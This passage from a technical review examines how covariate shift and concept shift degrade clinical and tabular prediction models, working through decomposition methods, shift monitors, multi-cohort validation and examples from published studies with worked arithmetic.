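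They solve this by comparing neighbouring points. They first match the source population to the target population by optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance, with a small penalty that guarantees a unique matching. The transport cost of this matching is the covariate shift, S_cov. For each matched pair, they then measure the distance between the outcome distributions at the two points. The average over all pairs is their version of concept shift, S_cpt, which is defined even if the populations have no covariate values in common.

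The two quantities give an upper bound on the model's error in the target:

target error ≤ source error + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_cpt

L_h is the fastest rate at which predictions change with the covariates. L′ and L are the fastest rates at which the loss changes with the prediction and the outcome, respectively.

In the running example, the best matching without the penalty has 40% of people low-risk in both cohorts, 20% high-risk in both, and 40% low-risk in A but matched to high-risk people in B. Event rates in these pairs differ by 10, 0 and 30 points, so S_cpt is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.16. The model's average absolute error in A is 0.24. Its predictions differ by 0.3 between the groups, and L′ and L are both 1 for absolute error. The bound is therefore 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the true error in B is 0.39.

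The new concept shift measure, S_cpt, isn't zero under pure covariate shift. If B had kept A's risks, S_cpt would still be 0.12, because the matching compares low-risk people with high-risk people. S_cpt alone therefore can't show whether p(y|x) has changed.

Concept shift is also hard to estimate because an analyst sees whether each person had the event, not that person's risk. The estimator therefore compares individual outcomes. For two samples from the same cohort A, the estimated concept shift would be about 0.24, because people with the same risk can have different outcomes. Chen and Xia show that the unpredictable variation in the outcome puts an upper bound on this bias, and they expect that variation to be small when the covariates predict well. That expectation is reasonable for digit recognition but not for most clinical outcomes.

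The bound worked well on a task with fairly predictable outcomes. Chen and Xia trained a neural network on 60 families of enzymes to predict the temperature at which each enzyme loses its structure, then tested it on 120 other families. The estimated bound was mostly just above the actual error and rose with it. Concept shift accounted for much of the network's failure. On PACS, a set of photographs and drawings, the bound was much looser but still followed the trend in the error.

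### Large distances without harm, and harm without large distances

A distance measures how large a change is, but a model's errors depend on where the change occurs. If A takes on B's mix of people and the risks stay the same, the KL is 0.335 and the ICI is 0. If A keeps its mix but the low-risk group's risk doubles, the KL is only 0.029, even when it includes the outcome, and the ICI is 8 points.

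*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) notes that much research on detecting shifts doesn't look for those that alter performance. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues point out in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) that tests that compare only covariates can raise false alarms, because they also react to shifts that don't reduce accuracy. They tested monitors for tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that predict new rows from a labelled table given as context, without retraining.

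Their own monitor briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on the new data while staying correct on a small set of labelled source data. Doing both is easier when the new data are unfamiliar, so the monitor raises an alarm when the final error on the labelled set is unusually low. Across 14 datasets, it detected harmful shifts at least as well as existing detectors and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The theory behind it covers only extreme shifts, and the condition the theory requires did not hold on any of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. A monitor that doesn't use outcomes cannot detect a doubling of risk among low-risk people if their covariates stay the same.

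*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) suggests using older data with known outcomes to reproduce the observed shift, then measuring the model's performance on that data. The analyst must first work out whether the population changed or the data pipeline broke, because either can produce the same shift.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared distances between populations with the shift gap on 15 prediction tasks. The shift gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on held-out source data and on target data. It clearly tracked the difference in outcome rates, with a correlation of about 0.7, but did not clearly track the distances for covariate shift or concept shift.

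This is weak evidence that covariate and concept shift matter less. The benchmark's measure of concept shift compares a network's internal responses to the covariates in each population and uses no target outcomes, so it is another measure of covariate shift. The two measures had a correlation of 0.99. Both reach tens of billions for two intensive-care tasks, while the covariate distance is below 100 for ten of the fifteen tasks. A few extreme values could therefore dominate any correlation.

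The link with outcome rates is partly arithmetical. In the task of predicting raised blood lead in children, all twelve models scored 97.1% on source data and 92.0% on target data. The 5.1-point drop equals the difference in outcome rates, as it would if every model predicted a normal result for every child.

Distances for individual patients may be more useful. Azizmalayeri and colleagues studied 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a new aortic valve inserted through a catheter. They trained a model on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). In all five hospitals, error increased as patients became less like the training patients. At one hospital, it rose slowly and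 then jumped in the tenth of patients who were least like them.

Some of this increase may have occurred because unusual patients were sicker, rather than because the predictions were worse. Even a prediction equal to the patient's true risk has an expected Brier score of about 0.03 when that risk is 3% and 0.09 when it is 10%. At another hospital, a gap in performance remained after the researchers matched the covariates, possibly because p(y|x) differed there.

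### Six hospitals' liver-surgery cohorts

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the distance between populations predicts model failure. Its models predicted five-year recurrence in patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, using seven kinds of information, including the number and size of the liver tumours.

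| Hospital | Surgery alone: patients | Recurrence | Surgery and chemotherapy: patients | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 157 | 78% | 388 | 71% |
| Yokohama | 117 | 76% | 70 | 90% |
| Rotterdam | 1,058 | 75% | – | – |
| Cleveland Clinic | 225 | 46% | 308 | 40% |
| Graz | 165 | 38% | 109 | 47% |
| Clermont-Ferrand | – | – | 648 | 51% |

Bertsimas and colleagues analysed the two treatment groups separately. In each group, they trained models on one cohort at a time and tested them on the other four, which gives 20 pairs of cohorts. They used three classes of model: Cox regression, random survival forests (averages of many decision trees) and optimal survival trees (single trees). For each pair, they averaged the ICI over the three classes and compared it with the KL divergence between the two cohorts' joint distributions of covariates and outcome. They also tried reweighting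 the training data, but this comparison used unweighted models.

Calibration tended to be worse at larger distances. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, was 0.614 for surgery alone and 0.738 for surgery with chemotherapy. The Johns Hopkins surgery-alone models had an ICI below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but near 0.35 in Graz. Someone who had validated them only in Rotterdam and Yokohama might have concluded that they would work anywhere.

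The study also proposes that a hospital choosing among published models use the one whose development cohort has the average outcome closest to the hospital's own. The difference in average outcome correlated with the ICI at 0.803 for surgery alone and 0.737 for surgery with chemotherapy. In the surgery-alone analysis, this rule selected the model with the lowest or second-lowest ICI at every hospital.

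The p-values overstate how firm these results are. Bertsimas and colleagues report 0.004 for the correlation of 0.614 and below 0.001 for the other three, which treats the 20 pairs as independent. But the pairs all come from five cohorts, and each cohort appears in eight of them. A test that accounted for this would shuffle the five cohorts' labels. There are only 120 ways to do this, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.008. The surgery-alone cohorts also form two clusters, three with recurrence of 75–78% and two with 38–46%, and the correlations there may largely reflect the difference between the clusters.

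The rule also works largely because of arithmetic. A model's average prediction in its own cohort is usually close to that cohort's event rate, and the ICI is always at least the difference between the average prediction and the event rate in the target. If the covariates don't explain why recurrence is 78% at Johns Hopkins and 38% in Graz, a Johns Hopkins model will predict about 78% on average in Graz and have an ICI of at least about 0.40. The reported value was near 0.35, so the covariates seem to have explained little of the difference. The KL divergence includes the outcome, so its correlation partly reflects the same arithmetic.

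The rule can fail when the covariates do explain the difference. Suppose a hospital has B's mix of people and A's risks, which gives an event rate of 28%. The model from cohort A, where the rate is 16%, would be perfectly calibrated at this hospital. But the rule picks the model from the label-shifted version of A, where the rate is 30%. That model predicts 20% and 60% for the two groups and would have an ICI of 16 points.

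To use the rule, a hospital also has to know its own average outcome. With that average and its patients' covariates, it could instead shift all of a model's predictions up or down until their average matches the actual one. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend their rule for cases where recalibration isn't feasible, but they don't compare it with this correction.

A model from a similar population can be well calibrated and still be of little use for deciding whom to treat. Graz was the surgery-alone cohort closest to Cleveland, and its model had a low ICI there. But it predicted a risk between about 20% and 45% for nearly every Cleveland patient, and its net benefit was almost the same as that of treating everyone. The models from Yokohama and Rotterdam predicted risks from about 30% to 90% for Johns Hopkins patients, and their net benefit was higher than that of treating everyone or treating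 no one over a useful range of thresholds.

### Making the data look more alike

If distance itself caused the errors, reducing it should improve predictions. Wang and colleagues tried this with a random forest that predicts in-hospital death in patients with sepsis and heart muscle injury. They trained it on 1,226 patients from MIMIC-IV, an American intensive-care database, and tested it on 962 patients from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital, and on 280 patients in Nanjing.

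The model's AUC was 0.81 in cross-validation on the training cohort, 0.82 in MIMIC-III and 0.76 in Nanjing. Differences in the covariates don't explain this pattern in any simple way. The median organ failure score, one of the model's eight inputs, was much higher in MIMIC-III (7) and Nanjing (8) than in the training cohort (4), yet the model ranked the MIMIC-III patients about as well as the training patients.

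The researchers then harmonised the variables with a high PSI, using bins from the training cohort to transform the values in the other two. The PSI fell for most variables. The AUC fell slightly, by 0.003 to 0.023, while the Brier score improved by up to 0.035. Harmonising can help if hospitals record the same thing differently. But if the Nanjing patients really had more organ failure, making their scores look like Boston's would remove predictive information.

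The better Brier score isn't clear evidence for harmonising either. The original model greatly overestimated risk in Nanjing, where 24% of patients died compared with 35% in the training cohort, so almost any change that lowered its predictions would have improved the score. Part of the overestimate came from the training method, which gave extra weight to patients who died. When Wang and colleagues removed that weighting without harmonising the data, the Brier score in Nanjing improved by 0.041, slightly more than with harmonising, and the AUC barely changed.

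## Separating covariate shift from concept shift in a performance drop

Once a hospital has outcomes for some of its patients, it can investigate why a model predicts worse for them than for the source population. The hospital may have more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, or its patients may have different risks than similar patients in the source population. Cai and colleagues developed a method that divides the rise in a model's average loss between these two causes.

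### The decomposition

The method starts from the expected loss at each x, which is the model's average loss among people with the same covariates x. The model trained on cohort A predicts 10% for a low-risk person, so its squared-error loss is 0.9² = 0.81 if the person has the event and 0.1² = 0.01 otherwise. A tenth of low-risk people in A have the event, so their expected loss is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. In B a fifth of low-risk people have it, so their expected loss is 0.17. The expected loss for high-risk people is 0.24 in both cohorts.

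Averaged over each cohort's own mix of people, the loss is 0.120 in A and 0.212 in B. To isolate concept shift, Cai and colleagues compare the two sets of expected losses over a single mix of people, which they call the shared distribution:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p and q are the covariate distributions of the source and target. The formula gives the most weight to kinds of people who are common in both. It gives 0.8 × 0.4/1.2 = 0.267 for the low-risk group and 0.2 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.150 for the high-risk group. Rescaled to sum to one, these weights make a shared mix of 64% low risk and 36% high risk.

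The analyst then moves from A to B in three steps, changing either the mix of people or their risks each time.

| Mix of people | Risks | Average loss | Increase | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (80/20) | A | 0.120 | – | – |
| Shared (64/36) | A | 0.144 | 0.024 | 26% |
| Shared (64/36) | B | 0.195 | 0.051 | 56% |
| B (40/60) | B | 0.212 | 0.017 | 18% |

Concept shift accounts for 56% of the rise. Covariate shift accounts for the other 44%, which comes from the source-to-shared and shared-to-target steps, where only the mix changes. Cai and colleagues advise against reading much into how the 44% divides between those two steps, because the division is partly arbitrary.

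The 56% also depends on the shared mix. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* uses a simpler two-part split that changes the mix first and then measures concept shift over the target's mix. For A and B, this makes concept shift only 35% of the rise. Measuring it over A's mix gives 70%, because A has more of the low-risk people whose risk changed. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the formula for the shared distribution. One of their alternatives, the smaller of p(x) and q(x), gives 58% here. An analyst who reports that concept shift caused "most" of a drop should therefore state which mix of people they measured it over.

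### Getting the weights from a classifier

Counting is enough to calculate p and q with two risk groups but is impractical with twenty covariates, so Cai and colleagues use a membership model, a classifier that tells the populations apart. They weight each person in the source and target populations by the predicted probability of belonging to the other, so people whom the classifier can place with confidence get little weight.

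If A and B supply equal numbers of records, a low-risk person has a 1/3 chance of coming from B and a high-risk person a 3/4 chance. Weighting A's records by these chances gives 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.267 and 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.150, the same values as before. Weighting B's records by the chance of coming from A also gives these values. The analyst can then estimate the two middle losses in the table, one as the weighted average loss in A and the other as the weighted average loss in B.

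Populations of unequal size need a correction. If α is the target's share of all the records and π(x) is the predicted probability of coming from the target, the weight for a source person is

π(x) / ((1 − α) π(x) + α (1 − π(x)))

and the weight for a target person has 1 − π(x) on top. Without the correction, the shared mix would depend on how many records each side happened to supply. With nine times as many from A as from B, it would be 46% low risk instead of 64%.

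The method needs outcomes from the target population, but fewer than training a new model would require. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the classifier, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so one can compute confidence intervals.

### Where the populations barely overlap

An analyst can compare risks between the two populations only for kinds of people present in both. If the source has no children, the classifier gives them no weight in the shared mix. The model's losses on children enter only in the step from the shared mix to the target, so they count as covariate shift.

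The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a group is rare in the source. Suppose 99% of people in the source are at low risk, the target has B's 40/60 mix, and the high-risk group's risk doubles from 40% to 80% while the low-risk group's risk stays at 10%. The average loss rises from 0.092 to 0.228. High-risk people make up only 3% of the shared mix, so the method assigns 2% of the rise to concept shift and about 95% to the shared-to-target step. But if the risks had stayed the same, the loss in the target would have been 0.180, so the doubled risk caused about a third of the rise. A large shared-to-target part therefore doesn't show whether the risks have changed among people the source hardly covers.

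### From diagnosis to remedy

Cai and colleagues match each part of the rise to a remedy. A large source-to-shared part suggests that the target has more of the people for whom the model already performed poorly, and reweighting the source data may help. If the concept shift part is large, they suggest collecting new outcomes in the target or adding covariates. If the shared-to-target part is large, they recommend collecting data on the kinds of people the source lacks.

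They tried this on 2018 US census data, predicting whether a person has a job, with shifts they constructed. In one case they left education out of the covariates, trained a model on West Virginia and tested it on Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to concept shift. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

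In another case, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Most of the drop came from the shared-to-target step, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, the source-to-shared step contributed more, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These are favourable tests, because the researchers knew which remedy should work.

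The analyst can also replace the covariates with other variables, such as the features a neural network computes from an image. Cai and colleagues did this for a network that classifies land use from satellite photographs. It was trained with domain-adversarial training, which pushes the network towards features that look alike in the source and target. This training reduced the loss from changes in the features but increased the loss from changes in how the features relate to the outcome, and the network did no better on the target than an ordinary one.

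Much of the rise in loss may remain even after retraining. In the running example, the model's predictions for high-risk people are exactly right, and having more of them raises the loss only because an event with a 40% chance is hard to predict. Most of the concept shift part has a similar explanation, since even a correct prediction for B's low-risk group would have an expected loss of 0.16, compared with the model's 0.17. Retraining on B would therefore reduce the average loss only from 0.212 to 0.208. The correction is still worth making because it would move the low-risk group's predicted risk above the 15% treatment threshold used earlier.

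### How often concept shift dominates

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, first released by Liu, Wang and colleagues in 2023, examines how common each kind of shift is in real tabular data. The August 2025 version covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of source and target populations, and concept shift was the most common kind.

The 2023 conference version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used five datasets and reported how much of each performance drop came from concept shift. It applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The table lists the seven pairs it examined most closely.

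| Prediction | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
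| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The R² column shows how closely target accuracy followed source accuracy across 22 kinds of model, each with 200 settings. An R² of 1 means a perfectly linear relation. The relation was strong in the two cases where covariate shift dominated and much weaker in the others, so where concept shift is large, the model that does best on source data may not do best on the target.

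Among pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, concept shift caused over half of the drop in 87.2% of cases and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction puts the share of pairs where concept shift was the main cause at 80%. Both passages give 169 as the number of pairs with drops this large, but this seems to be a mistake. The six natural settings have only 169 possible pairs, and at least one of them, New York from 2010 to 2017, had a smaller drop. The 87.2% figure also can't come from 169 pairs, since 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. Totals of 47, 94 or 141 would fit both percentages. The pairs are also far from independent, because each setting has only one source population.

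### Whether the result reflects the chosen data

The amount of concept shift found depends on which populations are compared. Liu and colleagues also split five widely used datasets by sex and race, training on the largest group and testing on the smallest. The model's error was only slightly higher than that of the best model trained on the smallest group itself, which suggests that the relation between covariates and outcome was similar across these groups. Some of the splits used the same census data that showed strong concept shift between states.

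The researchers then concentrated on differences between places, and chose pairs for close study that would show a range of concept shifts. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong says the team initially conjectured that concept shift was prevalent. The table's only natural comparison over time showed mostly covariate shift.

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tabular data because important variables are missing, and their income data has only nine covariates. Its fixed cut-off of $50,000 also means different things in places with different wages and living costs. A hospital with detailed records might find less concept shift, although more covariates would not remove a difference in how doctors define the outcome. The conference version of the paper covers only economic and traffic data, and they list medicine as a next step.

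Some of what the decomposition labels concept shift may be label shift. In the earlier example, where the event rate in A rises from 16% to 30% by pure label shift, the decomposition would attribute 92% of the rise in loss to concept shift, because p(y|x) changes in both groups. A decomposition that used the outcome instead of the covariates would attribute the whole rise to the change in the outcome rate. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which includes healthcare, reports a link between accuracy and outcome rates that either kind of shift could explain.

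The evidence supports suspecting concept shift first when a model with few covariates is moved to a distant place. It offers much less guidance for one hospital over time, or for two hospitals with rich and similar records.

### Finding the people whose risk has changed

A single percentage doesn't show where the concept shift is. Liu and colleagues find the affected people in three stages:

1. They weight both samples to the shared mix, as in the decomposition.
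2. They fit one prediction model to the weighted source data and another to the weighted target data.
3. They fit a small decision tree that predicts the absolute difference between the two models' predictions. Branches where the difference is large describe the affected people in terms of their covariates.

The models for A and B would predict 10% and 20%, respectively, for low-risk people, and both would predict 40% for high-risk people, so the tree would single out the low-risk group.

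Liu and colleagues applied the method to the income data, with 20,000 records from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. The tree picked out college-educated people working about 35 hours a week or more in fields such as management, finance, law and education. They then added 250 Puerto Rican records to the training data, drawn either at random or only from this group. The targeted records improved accuracy more than the random ones across five kinds of model.

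The running example shows why targeting can help. Of 250 people drawn at random from B, about 100 would be at low risk, and the standard error of their estimated event rate would be 4 points. Drawing all 250 from the low-risk group would reduce it to 2.5 points. The comparison in the Puerto Rico case study favors the method, because finding the region took thousands of Puerto Rican records with known incomes, and an analyst who already had those could train on them directly. Liu and colleagues present the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous test.

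The occupations in the region also suggested a missing covariate. Many of these jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the original census survey. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding English proficiency brought no significant improvement when they applied the Californian models to South Dakota.

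This is weaker evidence about language than it looks. In the data, 41% of Californians but 11% of Puerto Ricans earned more than $50,000. If Californians with poor English tend to earn less, the new column would lower the predictions for most Puerto Ricans, which would improve accuracy whatever the reason for their lower incomes.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for subgroups in which the existing model's loss has risen. A domain expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum rise worth reporting. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, explain changes in a model's average prediction by changes in how common subgroups are. Their method doesn't use outcomes, so it can't detect concept shift. Between A and B, it would attribute the whole rise in the average prediction to the high-risk group being more common in B.

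### Predicting concept shift before outcomes arrive

All the methods above for measuring concept shift need outcomes from the target. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, investigated whether the size of the covariate shift, which is visible immediately, can be used to bound the likely size of the unseen concept shift.

Jin and colleagues used data from two projects, Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline Project, in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. One experiment tested whether people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. The data covered 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they treated one site as the source and another as the target, then predicted the target's result from the source's full data and the target's covariates, which included age, gender, education, income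 and political ideology.

Even after adjustment for these covariates, 95% prediction intervals contained the target's result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals with no adjustment. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

They then put the two kinds of shift on a common scale. For covariate shift, they divide the difference between each covariate's source and target means by its standard deviation in the source, then take the root mean square across covariates. For concept shift, they take the part of the difference in results that the covariates don't explain, and divide it by the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in the source. On this scale, concept shift was usually smaller than covariate shift and tended to be larger where covariate shift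 was larger. The pattern disappeared or became less useful without the standardisation.

Intervals calculated by assuming that concept shift was no larger than covariate shift contained the target's result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. They were also much narrower than intervals based on the worst possible concept shift.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, independent chance events make one site's participants differ from another's. These events should shift measured and unmeasured characteristics by similar amounts, relative to their normal variation. But part of the unexplained variation in the results comes from random assignment to treatment, which is the same at every site, so the standardised concept shift tends to be smaller than the standardised covariate shift.

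This is consistent with the finding that concept shift causes most drops in accuracy. Covariates can differ greatly between populations and still have little effect on the result if they predict it poorly.

The bound may also be too wide to help, as the same calculation for the average event rate in A and B shows. The share of people at high risk rises from 0.2 in A to 0.6 in B, and its standard deviation in A is 0.4, so the covariate shift is 1.0. The concept shift is only 0.12. Applying A's risks to B's mix predicts an event rate of 28%, with an error bound of 35 points either way. The resulting interval contains the true rate of 32%, but it runs from 0% to 63%.

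Most of the studies estimated an average treatment effect, the difference in average outcome between people who received a treatment and people who didn't. A prediction model estimates each person's risk, which can change while the treatment effect stays the same. If everyone's risk rose by ten percentage points with or without treatment, the effect would not change, but every predicted risk would be ten points too low. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average while the individual predictions remain wrong.

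Jin and colleagues restrict their claim to settings like these replications, where researchers tried to keep everything the same and differences arose by accident. They say the model may fail when, for example, one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. Hospitals often differ systematically too, in their referral rules, drug codes and outcome definitions. So even a hospital whose patients closely resemble the source population can't rely on this result to rule out a large concept shift.

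## Testing a model across cohorts, and when only one is available

Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes in a new population is the surest way to find out whether the model works there. One such comparison is weak evidence about how the model will perform in the next population, so developers need results from several cohorts. With only one cohort, they can still look for the kinds of shift that would reduce the model's performance most.

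### Why one external validation proves little

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model is permanently validated, because performance depends on who the patients are, how staff measure them, and when. Even so, researchers often call a model "validated" after it has done well in one outside cohort.

One of their examples is a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19, tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The C-statistic averaged 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the value in a new cohort, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied even more. Actual deaths averaged 65% of the number predicted, with a prediction interval from 23% to 189%. Validation in a single cohort could therefore have given a result almost anywhere in these ranges.

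The drop in median C-statistic that Gulati and colleagues found in their survey of cardiovascular models is a useful warning about models in general, but a median over many models doesn't show how much one model's performance varies from place to place.

A model can score well at one site because it relies on how that site collects its data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a C-statistic of 0.78. The C-statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other characteristics. When they also matched patients on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A random split of the original data could not have revealed this reliance on hospital details, because the same scanners would appear in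 both parts.

A model that tests well can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The C-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so it did not reveal this widening gap.

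Some researchers declare a model valid if its C-statistic exceeds 0.7, or if the confidence interval in the new cohort includes the C-statistic the developers reported. Van Calster and colleagues find no scientific basis for either rule. The confidence-interval rule favours small studies, since their intervals are wider. They also question why some journals require an external validation in every article about a new model, because authors may respond by reporting one favourable result. They recommend a local validation before any hospital adopts a model, and cite a rule of thumb that this requires at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group.

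### Leaving out one cohort at a time

Developers who have data from several cohorts can test for transportability while they build the model. De Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data sets*, use internal-external cross-validation, which works as follows:

1. Set one cohort aside.
2. Build the model on all the others.
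3. Test it in the cohort set aside, and record its discrimination and calibration with their standard errors.
4. Repeat until every cohort has been set aside once.
5. Combine the results and, if they are good enough, fit a final model to all the cohorts together.

Ordinary cross-validation splits the data at random, so each test set closely resembles the training set. When one cohort is held out at a time, the test set differs from the training set as much as that cohort differs from the others. The final model is not itself tested on outside data, so the results indicate how well this way of building a model tends to work in a new cohort.

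A random-effects meta-analysis combines the results. It assumes that the model has a different true performance in each cohort, and that these values vary around a mean with standard deviation τ. A cohort whose estimate has standard error s gets the weight 1/(s² + τ²), so large cohorts count for more, but not in proportion to their size. There are then two intervals to report:

mean performance: m ± 1.96 × SE

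performance in a new cohort: m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here m is the estimated mean and SE is its standard error. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of cohorts.

Suppose a model's C-index averages 0.75 over eight cohorts, with τ = 0.05. If the cohorts are so large that chance error within each is negligible, SE is 0.05/√8 = 0.0177, and the interval for the mean is 0.72 to 0.78. With eight cohorts, t is 2.45, and the interval for a new cohort is 0.62 to 0.88. The next hospital's C-index has about a one in five chance of being below 0.70. Testing the model in 80 cohorts would narrow the interval for the mean to 0.74 to 0.76, but the interval for a new cohort would still be 0.65 to 0.85, because hospitals would differ as much as before.

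De Jong and colleagues warn that no available method estimates τ reliably from fewer than ten cohorts. The interval of 0.62 to 0.88 is therefore only a rough guide.

They applied the method to 10,014 patients in 11 studies of suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The model used three yes-or-no predictors: a history of cancer, recent surgery, and a difference of at least 3 cm between the calves. The C-statistic averaged 0.68, with a prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.75.

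On average, the model's calibration was almost perfect, because overestimates in some studies cancelled underestimates in others. The log-odds of its predictions needed an average correction of only 0.03, but the prediction interval for this correction ran from −1.22 to 1.27. A predicted risk of 20% could therefore mean a true risk of about 7% in one new hospital and 47% in another.

### Choosing predictors for consistency

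De Jong and colleagues also use the procedure to choose predictors. Starting from a basic model, they try adding each candidate predictor in turn and repeat the whole leave-one-cohort-out test each time. They keep the predictor that most reduces a score, and stop when none reduces it further:

score = λ × mean error + (1 − λ) × τ

The error is the Brier score, and τ is now its standard deviation between cohorts. The developer sets λ in advance. With λ = 1 only average error matters, and with λ = 0 only consistency matters.

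The choice of λ made a clear difference in detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, across 20 cohorts with 10,873 patients, all simulated to mimic real cohorts. With λ = 1, the C-statistic averaged 0.62, with a prediction interval of 0.46 to 0.75. With λ = 0, the procedure left out heart rate, among other changes, and the C-statistic averaged 0.58, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.65. This more consistent model was less likely to do worse than guessing in a new cohort, but it was also unlikely to do much better than guessing. De Jong and colleagues doubted that any of their models would predict well in a new cohort without local updating.

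Dropping a predictor whose effect varies between cohorts can make a model simpler and more consistent. But selecting for consistency doesn't always produce a simpler model. In the thrombosis data, the model chosen with λ = 0 had more terms than the one chosen with λ = 1, because interactions such as that between cancer and age helped make its errors more even. The two models had the same average C-statistic, 0.81, and almost the same prediction interval.

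Both thrombosis models gained much of their discrimination from D-dimer, a blood marker that the studies measured by different methods. In some studies, their average predicted risk was further off than that of the model with only three predictors. A developer who can easily correct the average risk at each hospital might accept the larger error in return for better ranking, but otherwise the three-predictor model may be safer.

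### Average, worst cohort, shift gap and regret

Developers can summarise results from several cohorts in other ways, and the choice of summary can determine which model looks best. Suppose a developer compares a simple model with a fuller one in three target cohorts, and also trains a separate local model in each cohort to see what is achievable there. The C-indices below are invented.

| | Simple model | Full model | Local model |
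|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source data | 0.74 | 0.83 | – |
| Target cohort 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Target cohort 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Target cohort 3 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Target average | 0.69 | 0.73 | – |
| Worst target cohort | 0.63 | 0.59 | – |
| Shift gap | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
| Largest relative regret | 14% | 11% | – |

The shift gap here uses the average over the target cohorts. Relative regret is the percentage by which a model's C-index falls below the local model's. The simple model's largest regret is in cohort 1 (0.12/0.84), and the full model's is in cohort 3 (0.07/0.66). The full model does better on the average and on largest regret, while the simple model does better on the worst cohort and the shift gap.

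The shift gap is the least useful of these on its own. A model that gives everyone the same risk has a C-index of 0.5 in every cohort, so its shift gap is zero. Someone who publishes one model for many hospitals will naturally care about the worst cohort, but cohort 3 is hard for any model, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, especially if some cohorts are small.

Regret accounts for how difficult each cohort is, but calculating it requires enough outcomes in every cohort to train a good local model. The average depends on which cohorts the developer happened to obtain. A hospital that resembles cohort 1 should ignore all four summaries and use the full model, which does much better on that cohort.

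### Searching one cohort for its worst subgroup

Many developers have only one cohort. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) proposes searching that cohort for the subgroup in which the model performs worst, because a future population might look like that subgroup. Distributionally robust optimisation, a training method covered later, minimises a worst-case loss of this kind.

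The analyst makes three choices:

- the fixed variables, Z, whose distribution in the subgroup must match that in the whole cohort
- the changeable variables, W, whose distribution may differ from that in the whole cohort among people with the same Z
- the size of the subgroup, as a share f of the cohort

Only Z and W can determine who is in the subgroup, so the search can't just pick people whose outcomes happened to contradict the model. The subgroup's size limits how extreme the shift can be, because no kind of person can become more than 1/f times as common. If nothing is fixed and all the covariates can change, the test covers covariate shift.

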